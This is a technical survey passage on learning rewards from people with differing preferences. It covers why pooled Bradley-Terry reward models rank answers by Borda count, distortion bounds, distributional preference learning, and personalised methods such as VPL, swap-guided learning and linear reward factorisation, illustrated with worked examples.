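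No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does and of the rest of the situation. The reward could include a bonus for sunny days without affecting any decision. But an observer can sometimes predict behaviour without knowing the full reward. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns provided enough information to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. Restricting the reward to a few known features can make it identifiable.

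All these results assume that the experts share one reward, so they do not cover people who want different things. If two drivers in different cities behave differently, the reason may be the traffic or what they want. Observing each driver in several environments would be safer, and Rolland and colleagues suggest it could replace observing several experts. This could identify each person's total reward, but not how it divides into shared and personal parts. Adding something to the shared part, R₀, and subtracting it from everyone's personal part leaves all behaviour unchanged.

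### What the shared part represents

In MSRD, the penalty on S_i determines how the reward is divided between the shared reward R₀ and the strategy rewards S_i. If all the strategies have equal weight, the penalty is smallest when R₀ is roughly the median of the demonstrators' rewards. (If training penalised the square of S_i, it would be the mean.) The inferred shared goal therefore depends on who takes part. Suppose three drivers value saving a minute at 0, 0 and 3 points. The median is 0, so caring about speed counts as the third driver's personal strategy. If a driver who values a minute at 3 points replaces one of the first two, the median becomes 3. Speed is then part of the shared goal, and not caring about it counts as the remaining driver's personal strategy.

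The order in which people take part can also matter. Chen and colleagues warn that FLAIR's shared reward may be biased if its first demonstrators are not varied enough, and suggest training on representative demonstrations beforehand. Someone then has to decide which people and strategies those demonstrations should represent.

In the table-tennis experiment with MSRD, the shared part matched the goal partly because the researchers had asked everyone to return the ball and kept only the successful attempts. With ordinary drivers, the shared part may include habits that nobody would call a goal. If most drivers glance at their phones at red lights, a reward that explains their behaviour will favour doing so, even if each of them would want a self-driving car to watch the road.

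The personal part of the reward may contain something that most people would endorse on reflection. If one driver in ten leaves extra room for cyclists, MSRD treats this as a strategy and keeps its weight small. A car that followed only the shared reward would pass cyclists as closely as most drivers do.

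## Pooled comparisons: what a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Chatbot training usually doesn't try to separate shared preferences from individual ones. A single Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to everyone's comparisons, gives each answer one score even where the raters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents.

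Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input. The value of answer a in hidden context z is u(a, z), where z may stand for the rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the instructions the rater was following. Instructions can differ because developers often merge comparisons that people made for different purposes. The reward model receives only a, so it has to combine the values for every z into one number.

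### Average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, the basis of a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b),

where comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win.

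The proof depends on what happens when training has finished. At that point, no small change to any score would reduce the cross-entropy. In a Bradley–Terry model, without any extra penalty on the scores, this is true only if the predicted average win rate of every answer equals its actual one:

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = BC(a).

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The model can be wrong about particular pairs as long as each answer's average is right.

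The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a network that can assign any score to any answer. In practice, the average covers only the answers the developers sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

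*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all the pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a pooled model scores red highest.

Green changes the result even though it is nobody's favourite. Without it, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. If a second, almost identical green were added, red would lead by 12 to 9. The weak answers in a dataset can therefore determine which of two better answers scores higher.

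*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this may be one reason, apart from any deliberate safety training, that some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

### A grant that most students do not need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on comparisons by its own customers, most of whom come from well-off families. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of the students gain 10 points from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 point because they have to read something irrelevant. The average student then gains

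0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons against an otherwise identical answer that omits it. If these are the only two answers, the model scores the one with the grant about 1.4 points lower (ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4), and a chatbot trained on these scores learns to leave the grant out. Mentioning the grant is worthwhile on average as soon as more than one student in eleven gains from it, but the pooled model would favour mentioning it only if more than half did.

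This calculation assumes that everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Noisy choices carry some information about how strong a preference is, because people with weak preferences more often pick the answer they like less. If each student followed the Bradley–Terry formula, 27% of the better-off students would pick the information anyway, but it would still lose, winning only about 42% of comparisons.

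The pooled model can also go wrong when the majority is right. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one answer is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. A second is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first answer has the highest mean (6, against 2.8 and 2), and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But the second has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for the first, because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

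### A simulation with a break at 0.8

To test the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated comparisons between options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, option a is worth a to everyone. At 0.8 and above, it is worth 2a to half the population and 0 to the other half. The mean utility of option a is therefore always a, so option 1 is best on average.

An option below 0.8 beats all lower options, which make up a share a of the total. It also beats the top fifth of options for the half of people who find those options worthless, which adds 0.1. Its Borda count is therefore a + 0.1.

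Among people who like options above 0.8, such an option a beats everything below it, for an average of a. Among the rest, it ties with the others in the top fifth and loses to everything else, for an average of 0.1. The average of the two groups is (a + 0.1)/2.

| Option | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

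A pooled model therefore scores option 0.79 well above option 1 and gives options 0.80 and 0.35 the same score. The scores learned in the simulation closely matched the Borda count and differed from mean utility where the theorem predicts.

### When pooling recovers the average

Pooling does rank answers by mean utility under one condition that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify. Individual departures from the mean must be independent from one answer to the next and must follow the same distribution for every answer. (The distribution must also satisfy a mild technical requirement, which bell curves and uniform distributions meet.)

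Tastes rarely fit this description, though careless slips may. Someone who likes brevity will value most short answers more than the average person does, so that person's departures from the average are not independent. The departures also differ in spread, since students disagree far more about the value of the grant than about the value of correct spelling.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make a weaker assumption, that people's utilities vary symmetrically around the mean. The majority on each pair then favours the answer with the higher mean utility. Standard training can still get the ranking wrong, because it fits the size of each majority as well as its direction. Their method minimises only the number of comparisons the model gets wrong, so the model predicts the majority's choice wherever it can.

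They tested it on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. Standard training ordered about 13% of pairs differently from the ranking by mean utility, and the new method less than 8%. The new method also did better than one that sorts people into two, three or five groups with a reward model for each. But it would not correct the result in the grant case, where opinions are lopsided and the majority favours the wrong option.

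No method can recover mean utility from pooled comparisons in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for a mean of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for a mean of −1. If people always pick what they prefer, B wins half its comparisons in both populations, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish them.

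Recording who made each comparison would not reveal the mean here either, because someone who always picks B does so whether B is worth 3 or 1 to them. But it would let a system give B to the people who want it and A to the rest, which in both populations is better than giving everyone the same answer.

### Counting ranks instead of strength

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda count in a form that shows what it leaves out:

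BC(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a, z)).

For a person z, F_z converts a value into a rank, which is the share of all answers that this person values less, with ties counting half. Mean utility averages the values themselves, so if the grant were worth 1,000 points to low-income students instead of 10, the mean benefit would rise from 1.2 to 199.2, while the Borda count would stay the same.

Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Suppose the values one person assigns to different answers follow a bell curve. An answer that rises from the middle to one standard deviation above it overtakes 34% of the others. An answer that rises from two standard deviations above the middle to three gains as much value but overtakes only 2%.

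Noisy choices weaken this effect but don't remove it. Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how much each person influences a pooled model when the differences between answers follow a bell curve. It implies that someone whose scores for two answers typically differ by 10 points influences the model only about twice as much as someone whose scores typically differ by 1.

In the grant example this is a fault, because the strong preference reflects a real need and the cost to everyone else is small. But suppose that 5% of users gain 100 points from answers that ridicule a religious minority, while everyone else loses 2. The mean benefit is 3.1 points, so a system that maximised mean utility would give those answers. A pooled model would not, because they lose 95% of their comparisons with polite ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme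 preferences could be dangerous.

The same property protects the public from fanatics and deprives poor students of useful advice. Deciding whether a strong preference is more like the fanatics' or the students' requires judging its content, and comparisons do not provide that judgement. The protection is also incomplete, because raters can still gain influence by misreporting which answer they prefer.

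### Reporting disagreement without saying who disagrees

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

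where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, it should win only 63%. The other version, called categorical, gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate camps.

Telling whether people are divided or indifferent still takes more than a single close vote; it requires comparisons with other answers. In the simulation, option 0.9 wins half its comparisons with option 0.1 and half with option 0.7. An option of middling quality, such as 0.4, would always beat 0.1 and always lose to 0.7. A large standard deviation therefore explains option 0.9's results better than a middling mean does, and the trained models did assign high variance to options above 0.8.

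To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of μ across answers / (variance of μ across answers + average σ²).

If everybody agreed, r² would be 1. One test of r² used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a single model is trained on both kinds of comparison, the criterion becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects the raters' choices but is not part of the model's input.

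| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but r² values can be compared only within the same version. The categorical version produced an r² of 0.53 on the harmlessness data, and the other version produced the same value on the combined data, so no particular value of r² indicates that a dataset is mixed.

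In the original data, most of the prompts for the harmlessness comparisons tried to provoke harmful answers, so a model could work out the criterion from the prompt. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The drop in r² shows that the method can detect a large, partly artificial conflict between two sets of instructions. It is weaker evidence that the method can measure ordinary disagreement between people.

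Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a further problem with the version that uses means and standard deviations. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine how large the disagreement is. (The doubling cancels out in r².)

To address this, they add two rough labels for each answer, which record whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are 0 and 2. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 2, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

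The added labels improved reward models on four datasets with divided raters. But Fang and colleagues derived them from automatic scores or ratings they had combined into one number per answer. Such labels can fix the scale but add little information about how people disagree.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot distinguish two opposed groups from a broad spread of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can produce several peaks, and it did so more often for answers on which human raters disagreed more.

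It is less clear how to use this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that one cautious option is to score each answer by the low end of its range. That makes sense if the low scores represent serious harm. But in the grant example, the low end is the 1 point that better-off students lose, so a chatbot using this rule would still leave out the grant information. They also recommend that developers examine divisive answers themselves before releasing a system.

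Even a perfect distribution for the grant, with 20% of students at +10 and 80% at −1, would not identify which kind of student is asking. The method also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so unlike a person vector, it does not record whether people who like one divisive answer also like another.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

The grant example shows that pooling can choose the worse answer, but not how much worse it can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio called distortion:

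distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained system,

taken in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiplier β, so that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

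(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices show how much they care only through how often they pick the answer they like less, and consistent people rarely pick it.

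The proof uses a population much like the students. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the pooled data don't distinguish it from the rest. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. A system that cannot identify it loses a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

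This limit applies to every method only when each person makes a single comparison. With two or more, a method that kept each person's comparisons together might detect the minority. Standard RLHF does not keep them together, and its distortion can be worse than the limit. If training can change the language model without restriction, its worst-case distortion lies between roughly β and a multiple of β².

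Developers usually keep the model close to its starting point, and under this restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involving answers A and B are against a third answer, C, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. But the starting model hardly ever produces C, so training has to favor A or B based on scores that are weak evidence of how the two compare with each other.

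An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this and attains the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the colour example, it would choose blue.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF by attributing the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model produces. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution and training limits extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF is at most a multiple of β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Otherwise, in a typical setting, it grows in proportion to β and to a measure of the mismatch. Developers can reduce this part of the loss by asking people to compare the starting model's answers, but the loss from not knowing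 how much people care remains.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They gave each method one simulated comparison per person, then used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Even so, Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 for the group it served worst, meaning that group got 78% of the benefit it would have got from its best single mixture of coffees.

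Brodkey and colleagues compared Nash learning with their own method, which uses each person's group memberships, such as age band, gender and coffee expertise, and can serve different mixtures to different people. Their method's distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, because its single mixture for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so their method's benefit may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the data.

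Knowing a person's group helps only as far as the group predicts what that person wants. If everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the distortion for that group can fall to almost 1 with enough data. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a pooled model. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. For the college chatbot, family income would be an obvious choice, but the company would have to ask every student about it, during training and afterwards.

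## Variational Preference Learning: inferring a person's vector from a few choices

A college chatbot would not need to ask students about family income if it could infer which answers each of them finds useful. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the encoder-based method of Poddar and colleagues, aims to infer this from a handful of comparisons by each person.

### From comparisons to a vector

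For chatbot answers, VPL works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. For each comparison the person has made, a small network combines the lists for the chosen and the rejected answer into one.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison, merges the results. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the person's vector, which has 512 numbers in the smaller version.
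4. The system draws a vector z from these bell curves and appends it to the list for a new answer. A second network turns the combination into a score.

The probability that the person prefers A to B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with r(A, z) and r(B, z) as the scores. The bell curves should be narrow for someone who picked the shorter answer all eight times and wide for someone whose choices conflict.

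Each comparison the model has to predict appears four or eight times in training, each time with a different sample of the same person's other choices. Poddar and colleagues found this essential with larger datasets, presumably because it teaches the encoder to give a person a similar vector whichever choices it receives.

### The two terms of the objective

Training maximises the average over people of

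E[log P(the person's choice | z)] − β × KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards vectors that make the person's choices probable. E is the average over vectors drawn from q, the encoder's distribution for that person. The second term keeps q close to p, a prior distribution that is the same for everyone, usually a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. For a vector with a single number, of mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

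½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

This is 0 if q equals the prior and 2.3 if μ is 2 and s is 0.5. Placing someone far from the centre, or very precisely, therefore adds a penalty, which is worth accepting only if the predictions improve enough. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. The second term also makes a vector drawn at random from the prior resemble the vector of a plausible person, which matters when training a policy.

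For their main language experiments, however, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0, which removes the second term. Without that term, nothing rewards the encoder for keeping its bell curves wide, so their width is probably a poor measure of the uncertainty about a person's vector.

### One policy for everyone

It is hard to infer the scale of a person's scores from comparisons alone. Suppose two people always choose A over B. Scoring A 5 points above B gives A a 99.3% probability of being chosen, and scoring it 50 points above gives practically 100%. Training may therefore produce a difference of 5 points for one person and 50 for the other, although they make the same choices. If a single network then learns to act for both, the second person's larger rewards will dominate its training.

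Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the average probability that an outcome s beats other outcomes s′:

r′(s, z) = average over s′ of P(s preferred to s′ | z).

This is the person's own Borda count, which always lies between 0 and 1. It makes the scales similar enough for training, but it cannot show which of two people cares more.

The researchers then train one policy that takes the situation and a person vector as input. For each recorded trajectory, the system draws a vector from the prior and scores the trajectory as someone with that vector would. The policy learns to earn high scores for any vector. For a new person, the encoder computes a vector from their answers to a few questions, and the policy needs no further training.

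Some questions are more informative than others. If everybody prefers birds to rabbits but people disagree about dogs and cats, only a question about dogs and cats helps to place a newcomer. VPL samples small batches of questions and goes through every possible pattern of answers (eight patterns for a batch of three). It then picks the batch whose answers would give the most information about the person's vector. The calculation treats all patterns as equally likely, so it might overrate a question that everyone answers the same way. Even so, in simulated control tasks the chosen questions performed as well as twice as many random ones.

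### Simulated robots and constructed users

Poddar and colleagues constructed every user in their experiments. In the robot simulations, a program with a known reward function made the choices. One task was to steer a point through a maze to whichever goal the user preferred, with either two or ten goals to choose from. In another, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places. In a third, a mobile robot had to leave a bowl in one of five places around the house.

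The pooled model averaged the two goals in the maze, and its policy went to the wrong place. In the bowl task, it learned to use the desk, which most users preferred. VPL served individual users much better, and in the maze it did about as well as a policy that received the true goal. It kept a clear advantage when the bowl task grew to 100 users.

The language experiments tested only the reward model and did not train a chatbot. In the first dataset, Pets, two types of user compare sentences about animals. Both types like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The other datasets use UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One type of user always picks the more helpful answer and another always picks the more honest one. A version with four types adds a user who picks by truthfulness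 and one who picks by how well the answer follows instructions. The researchers removed the pairs on which all types agreed.

The table shows held-out accuracy in per cent. It includes distributional preference learning, which estimates how divisive an answer is but not who likes it.

| Data | Network | Pooled | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
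| Pets, dogs against cats | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | Llama 2 (7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

With two types who disagree on every pair, a pooled model can only get about half right, so 75% is a large gain. VPL remained more accurate than the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, its accuracy fell to that of the pooled model. When all the choices came from one type, VPL did no worse than the pooled model (77.2% against 77.0%).

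But the encoder's task was easy. It only had to tell two or four types of user apart, and the comparisons it received came from a fixed pool of 100 questions, or 16 for Llama 2. In the two-type data, the answer to any one of these questions reveals the type, so the encoder could have memorised what each answer meant. Real people don't divide neatly into two types, and few would answer the same set of questions before using a chatbot.

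### When the reward model stops using the vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on a much larger version of the UltraFeedback data, using newer Llama networks. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone practically the same vector, so VPL effectively became a single reward model. Its accuracy was 57.03%, compared with 57.07% for a pooled model.

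Researchers already knew this failure, called posterior collapse, from other models that train an encoder this way. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) defines it as at least one number in the vector becoming uninformative during training. When this happens, the encoder's distribution for that number matches the prior whatever the input. Kim and Kim appear to be the first to report it in preference learning.

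They suggest two causes. First, people's choices are noisy and long, varied texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the vectors are unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore them. Second, the reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, from which it can predict many choices without information about the person. Once the vector no longer improves predictions, the second term of the objective favours giving everyone the prior, which reduces that term to zero.

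Collapse does not seem to require a strong pull towards the prior, though. Kim and Kim tried three values of β. On the two-type data, every number in the vector became inactive at the smallest value, while about 90% stayed active at the middle value. With four types, VPL collapsed at all three values.

Two other groups also found almost no benefit from VPL on their own versions of the two-type data. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), whose team included two of VPL's developers, measured 58.4% for VPL and 58.1% for a pooled model in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured 50.2% for VPL and 49.9% for a pooled model in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. Both groups used different networks, datasets and numbers of comparisons from the original study, so it is unclear which change removed the gain.

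### Making an opposite person

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of each person's comparisons and running the encoder again. The swap simulates someone with the opposite preferences while keeping the texts the same. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, its output should change.

In a run on Pets that did not collapse, the mean of the vector reversed its sign. For example, the opposite of someone at (1.2, −0.5) would be at about (−1.2, 0.5). The standard deviations stayed the same, which makes sense because both sets of choices are equally strong evidence. In a collapsed run, the means and standard deviations were the same for both people. Collapse occurred with the larger of the two Llama networks, even on data as simple as Pets.

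The swap test is useful because it doesn't require knowing what types of people there are, which nobody knows for real users. But it tests only the encoder, and a vector can depend on a person's choices without helping the reward model predict new ones. At one setting on the two-type data, 88% of the numbers in VPL's vector were active, yet its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the pooled model.

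Kim and Kim also test the reward model directly by replacing the person's vector with a random one from the prior and checking whether the person's choices become less probable. In collapsed runs, the replacement made almost no difference.

### Swap-guided learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, builds the mirror pattern into training. It has three parts, the first of which is an extra penalty:

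½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + η × ½[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)].

μ and μ′ are the mean vectors of the person and their opposite, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the first term of the penalty is 1 if the two people get the same mean vector and 0 if their mean vectors point in opposite directions. The second term, weighted by η, penalizes differences between their variances.

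The second part reshapes the encoder's bell curve so that it can have several peaks. The encoder outputs another list of numbers for each side, c for the person and c′ for the opposite. Half the difference, (c − c′)/2, contains only what depends on the direction of the choices and controls how far the vector shifts. Half the sum, (c + c′)/2, contains only what is the same for both, such as the subjects of the questions, and controls how much the vector stretches.

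In the third part, the reward model uses the vector to rescale and shift the numbers that represent an answer, instead of appending it to them. This is meant to give a clear vector a large effect on the score and an uncertain one a small effect.

| Data | Llama network | Pooled | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100 |
| Two types | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
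| Two types | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four types | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four types | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

With four types, the share of active numbers rose from zero to 82% for the smaller network and 96% for the larger, and training took less than 2% longer. The reshaping step seems to matter most. With the larger network, adding the penalty to VPL without reshaping did not improve accuracy, and removing the penalty from the full method reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points. With the smaller network, removing the penalty reduced accuracy by 3 points.

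The method also needs enough comparisons from each person. Kim and Kim normally supplied up to eight. When they supplied only two to four, the method's advantage over the pooled model on the four-type data fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. Wang and colleagues used four comparisons and smaller networks. In their tests on the two-type data, the method raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.7% with one network and to 50.6% with another. All these users were again constructed.

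Using the penalty also assumes that the opposite of each person's preferences is worth modelling. This is reasonable for dog lovers, since some people prefer cats, but few people want unhelpful answers. Training may therefore reserve part of the space of vectors for preferences that almost nobody has.

### Why average accuracy hides the failure

A collapsed model still predicts what most people choose, so its average accuracy can look good. Suppose people agree on 80% of pairs, and on the rest a 90% majority wants one answer and a 10% minority wants the other. A model that gives everyone the majority's answer is right every time for the majority and 80% of the time for the minority, for an average of 98%. A perfect personal model would score 100%, and a developer could easily attribute the 2-point gap to careless choices, even though the minority gets the wrong answer on every disputed pair.

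The results for Pets show the same pattern. Poddar and colleagues' pooled model scored 94.9% on all pairs but only 63.3% on pairs comparing dogs with cats.

Minorities therefore lose the most, as they do with an ordinary pooled model. Kim and Kim argue this but do not measure accuracy separately for each group. A collapsed model is more dangerous in one respect, because its developers may believe they have dealt with the problem when the system collects each person's choices and computes a vector from them. They would notice the failure if they measured the model's accuracy for each person on disputed pairs only, then repeated the test with other people's vectors.

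### A paragraph in place of a vector

Nam and colleagues attribute VPL's weak results to the difficulty of compressing a person's text into a fixed-length vector. In their method, PLUS, a language model instead writes a short summary of the person from their past conversations, and a reward model takes this summary as input along with the answer. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write summaries that raise the probability the reward model assigns to the person's choices, while the reward model learns to use the summaries.

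An untrained model tends to describe what people talked about rather than what they liked. For one cat lover in Pets, it wrote only that the user seemed to enjoy affectionate and playful qualities in pets, while the trained model wrote that the user wanted to read about cats and not dogs.

On the two-type data, PLUS reached 69.4%, about the same as a model that received the user's true type (69.1%). After training only on people who preferred dogs or cats, PLUS predicted choices between birds and rabbits with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for VPL. But when Wang and colleagues tested PLUS on their version of the two-type data, it scored only about 51–52%.

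The advantage was much smaller with real people in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. On new conversations with people from the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, VPL 60.4% and a pooled model 59.8%. All the personal models did poorly on people outside the training data.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) also write descriptions of real people but do not train a model for each of them. A language model generates possible reasons why a person preferred each answer, and the system keeps those that help it predict that person's other choices. It turns these into a written persona and adds a few of the person's most informative comparisons. A language model judge then uses the persona and comparisons to predict new choices.

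This raised the judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% with the largest Llama model and users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. The past comparisons alone also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone lowered accuracy to 53.7%, though personas did help a smaller model. With the two smaller Llama models, VPL scored 55–57% on the Chatbot Arena users and a pooled reward model scored 68–69%, but the pooled model had far more training data.

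A summary has the advantage that people can read and correct it, but it can also be wrong about them. Ryan and colleagues used a language model to judge how well each persona matched what the person had said they wanted from a chatbot. The judge rated 56% of the personas from the largest model a strong match, compared with 46–47% when the persona belonged to someone else.

The problem that the swap test exposes also occurs with text. Wang and colleagues gave reward models a person's past comparisons as text, then reversed enough of the labels to imply the opposite preference. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the text, since it raised their training accuracy from about 50% to at least 97% on two types, but they had apparently memorised cues other than which answer the person chose.

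Nor is a vector too small for the task. Telling two types apart takes a single bit, and VPL's vectors have hundreds of numbers. The difficulty must lie in learning to extract that bit from the text. Wang and colleagues' own method does this without a separate encoder, by adjusting some of the reward model's weights for each person. In the one-layer version they analyse, the adjustment is

W_person − W_shared = η v [Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)]ᵀ,

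where k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected answer, η is a step size and v is the same for everyone. The sum in brackets is in effect a person vector, and swapping every pair reverses its sign exactly. With four comparisons per person, the method scored 75.4% on the two-type data.

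## Personal weights on shared reward features

VPL's encoder sometimes fails to turn a person's choices into a useful vector. A linear reward model does without an encoder and uses the person's vector as weights on shared features:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is the list of d features of answer y to prompt x, and w_h is the list of person h's weights. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Barreto and colleagues arrived at this design at about the same time as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, who described it in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). LoRe, a close variant, also appeared around then.

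### Two people and three answers

Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, and someone asks a chatbot how to turn down a wedding invitation. Maria cares only about brevity, so her weights are (1, 0). Tom likes warmth and dislikes brevity, so his are (−1, 1).

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Maria's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one curt line | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| B, a long, kind letter | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
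| C, a short, friendly note | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Maria picks A over C with a probability of 73%, and Tom picks B over C with a probability of 95%.

Now a new user, Leila, picks C over A and then C over B. The features of C minus those of A are (−1, 2), and the features of C minus those of B are (2, −1). Her weights are the ones that maximise

ln σ(−w₁ + 2w₂) + ln σ(2w₁ − w₂) − (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

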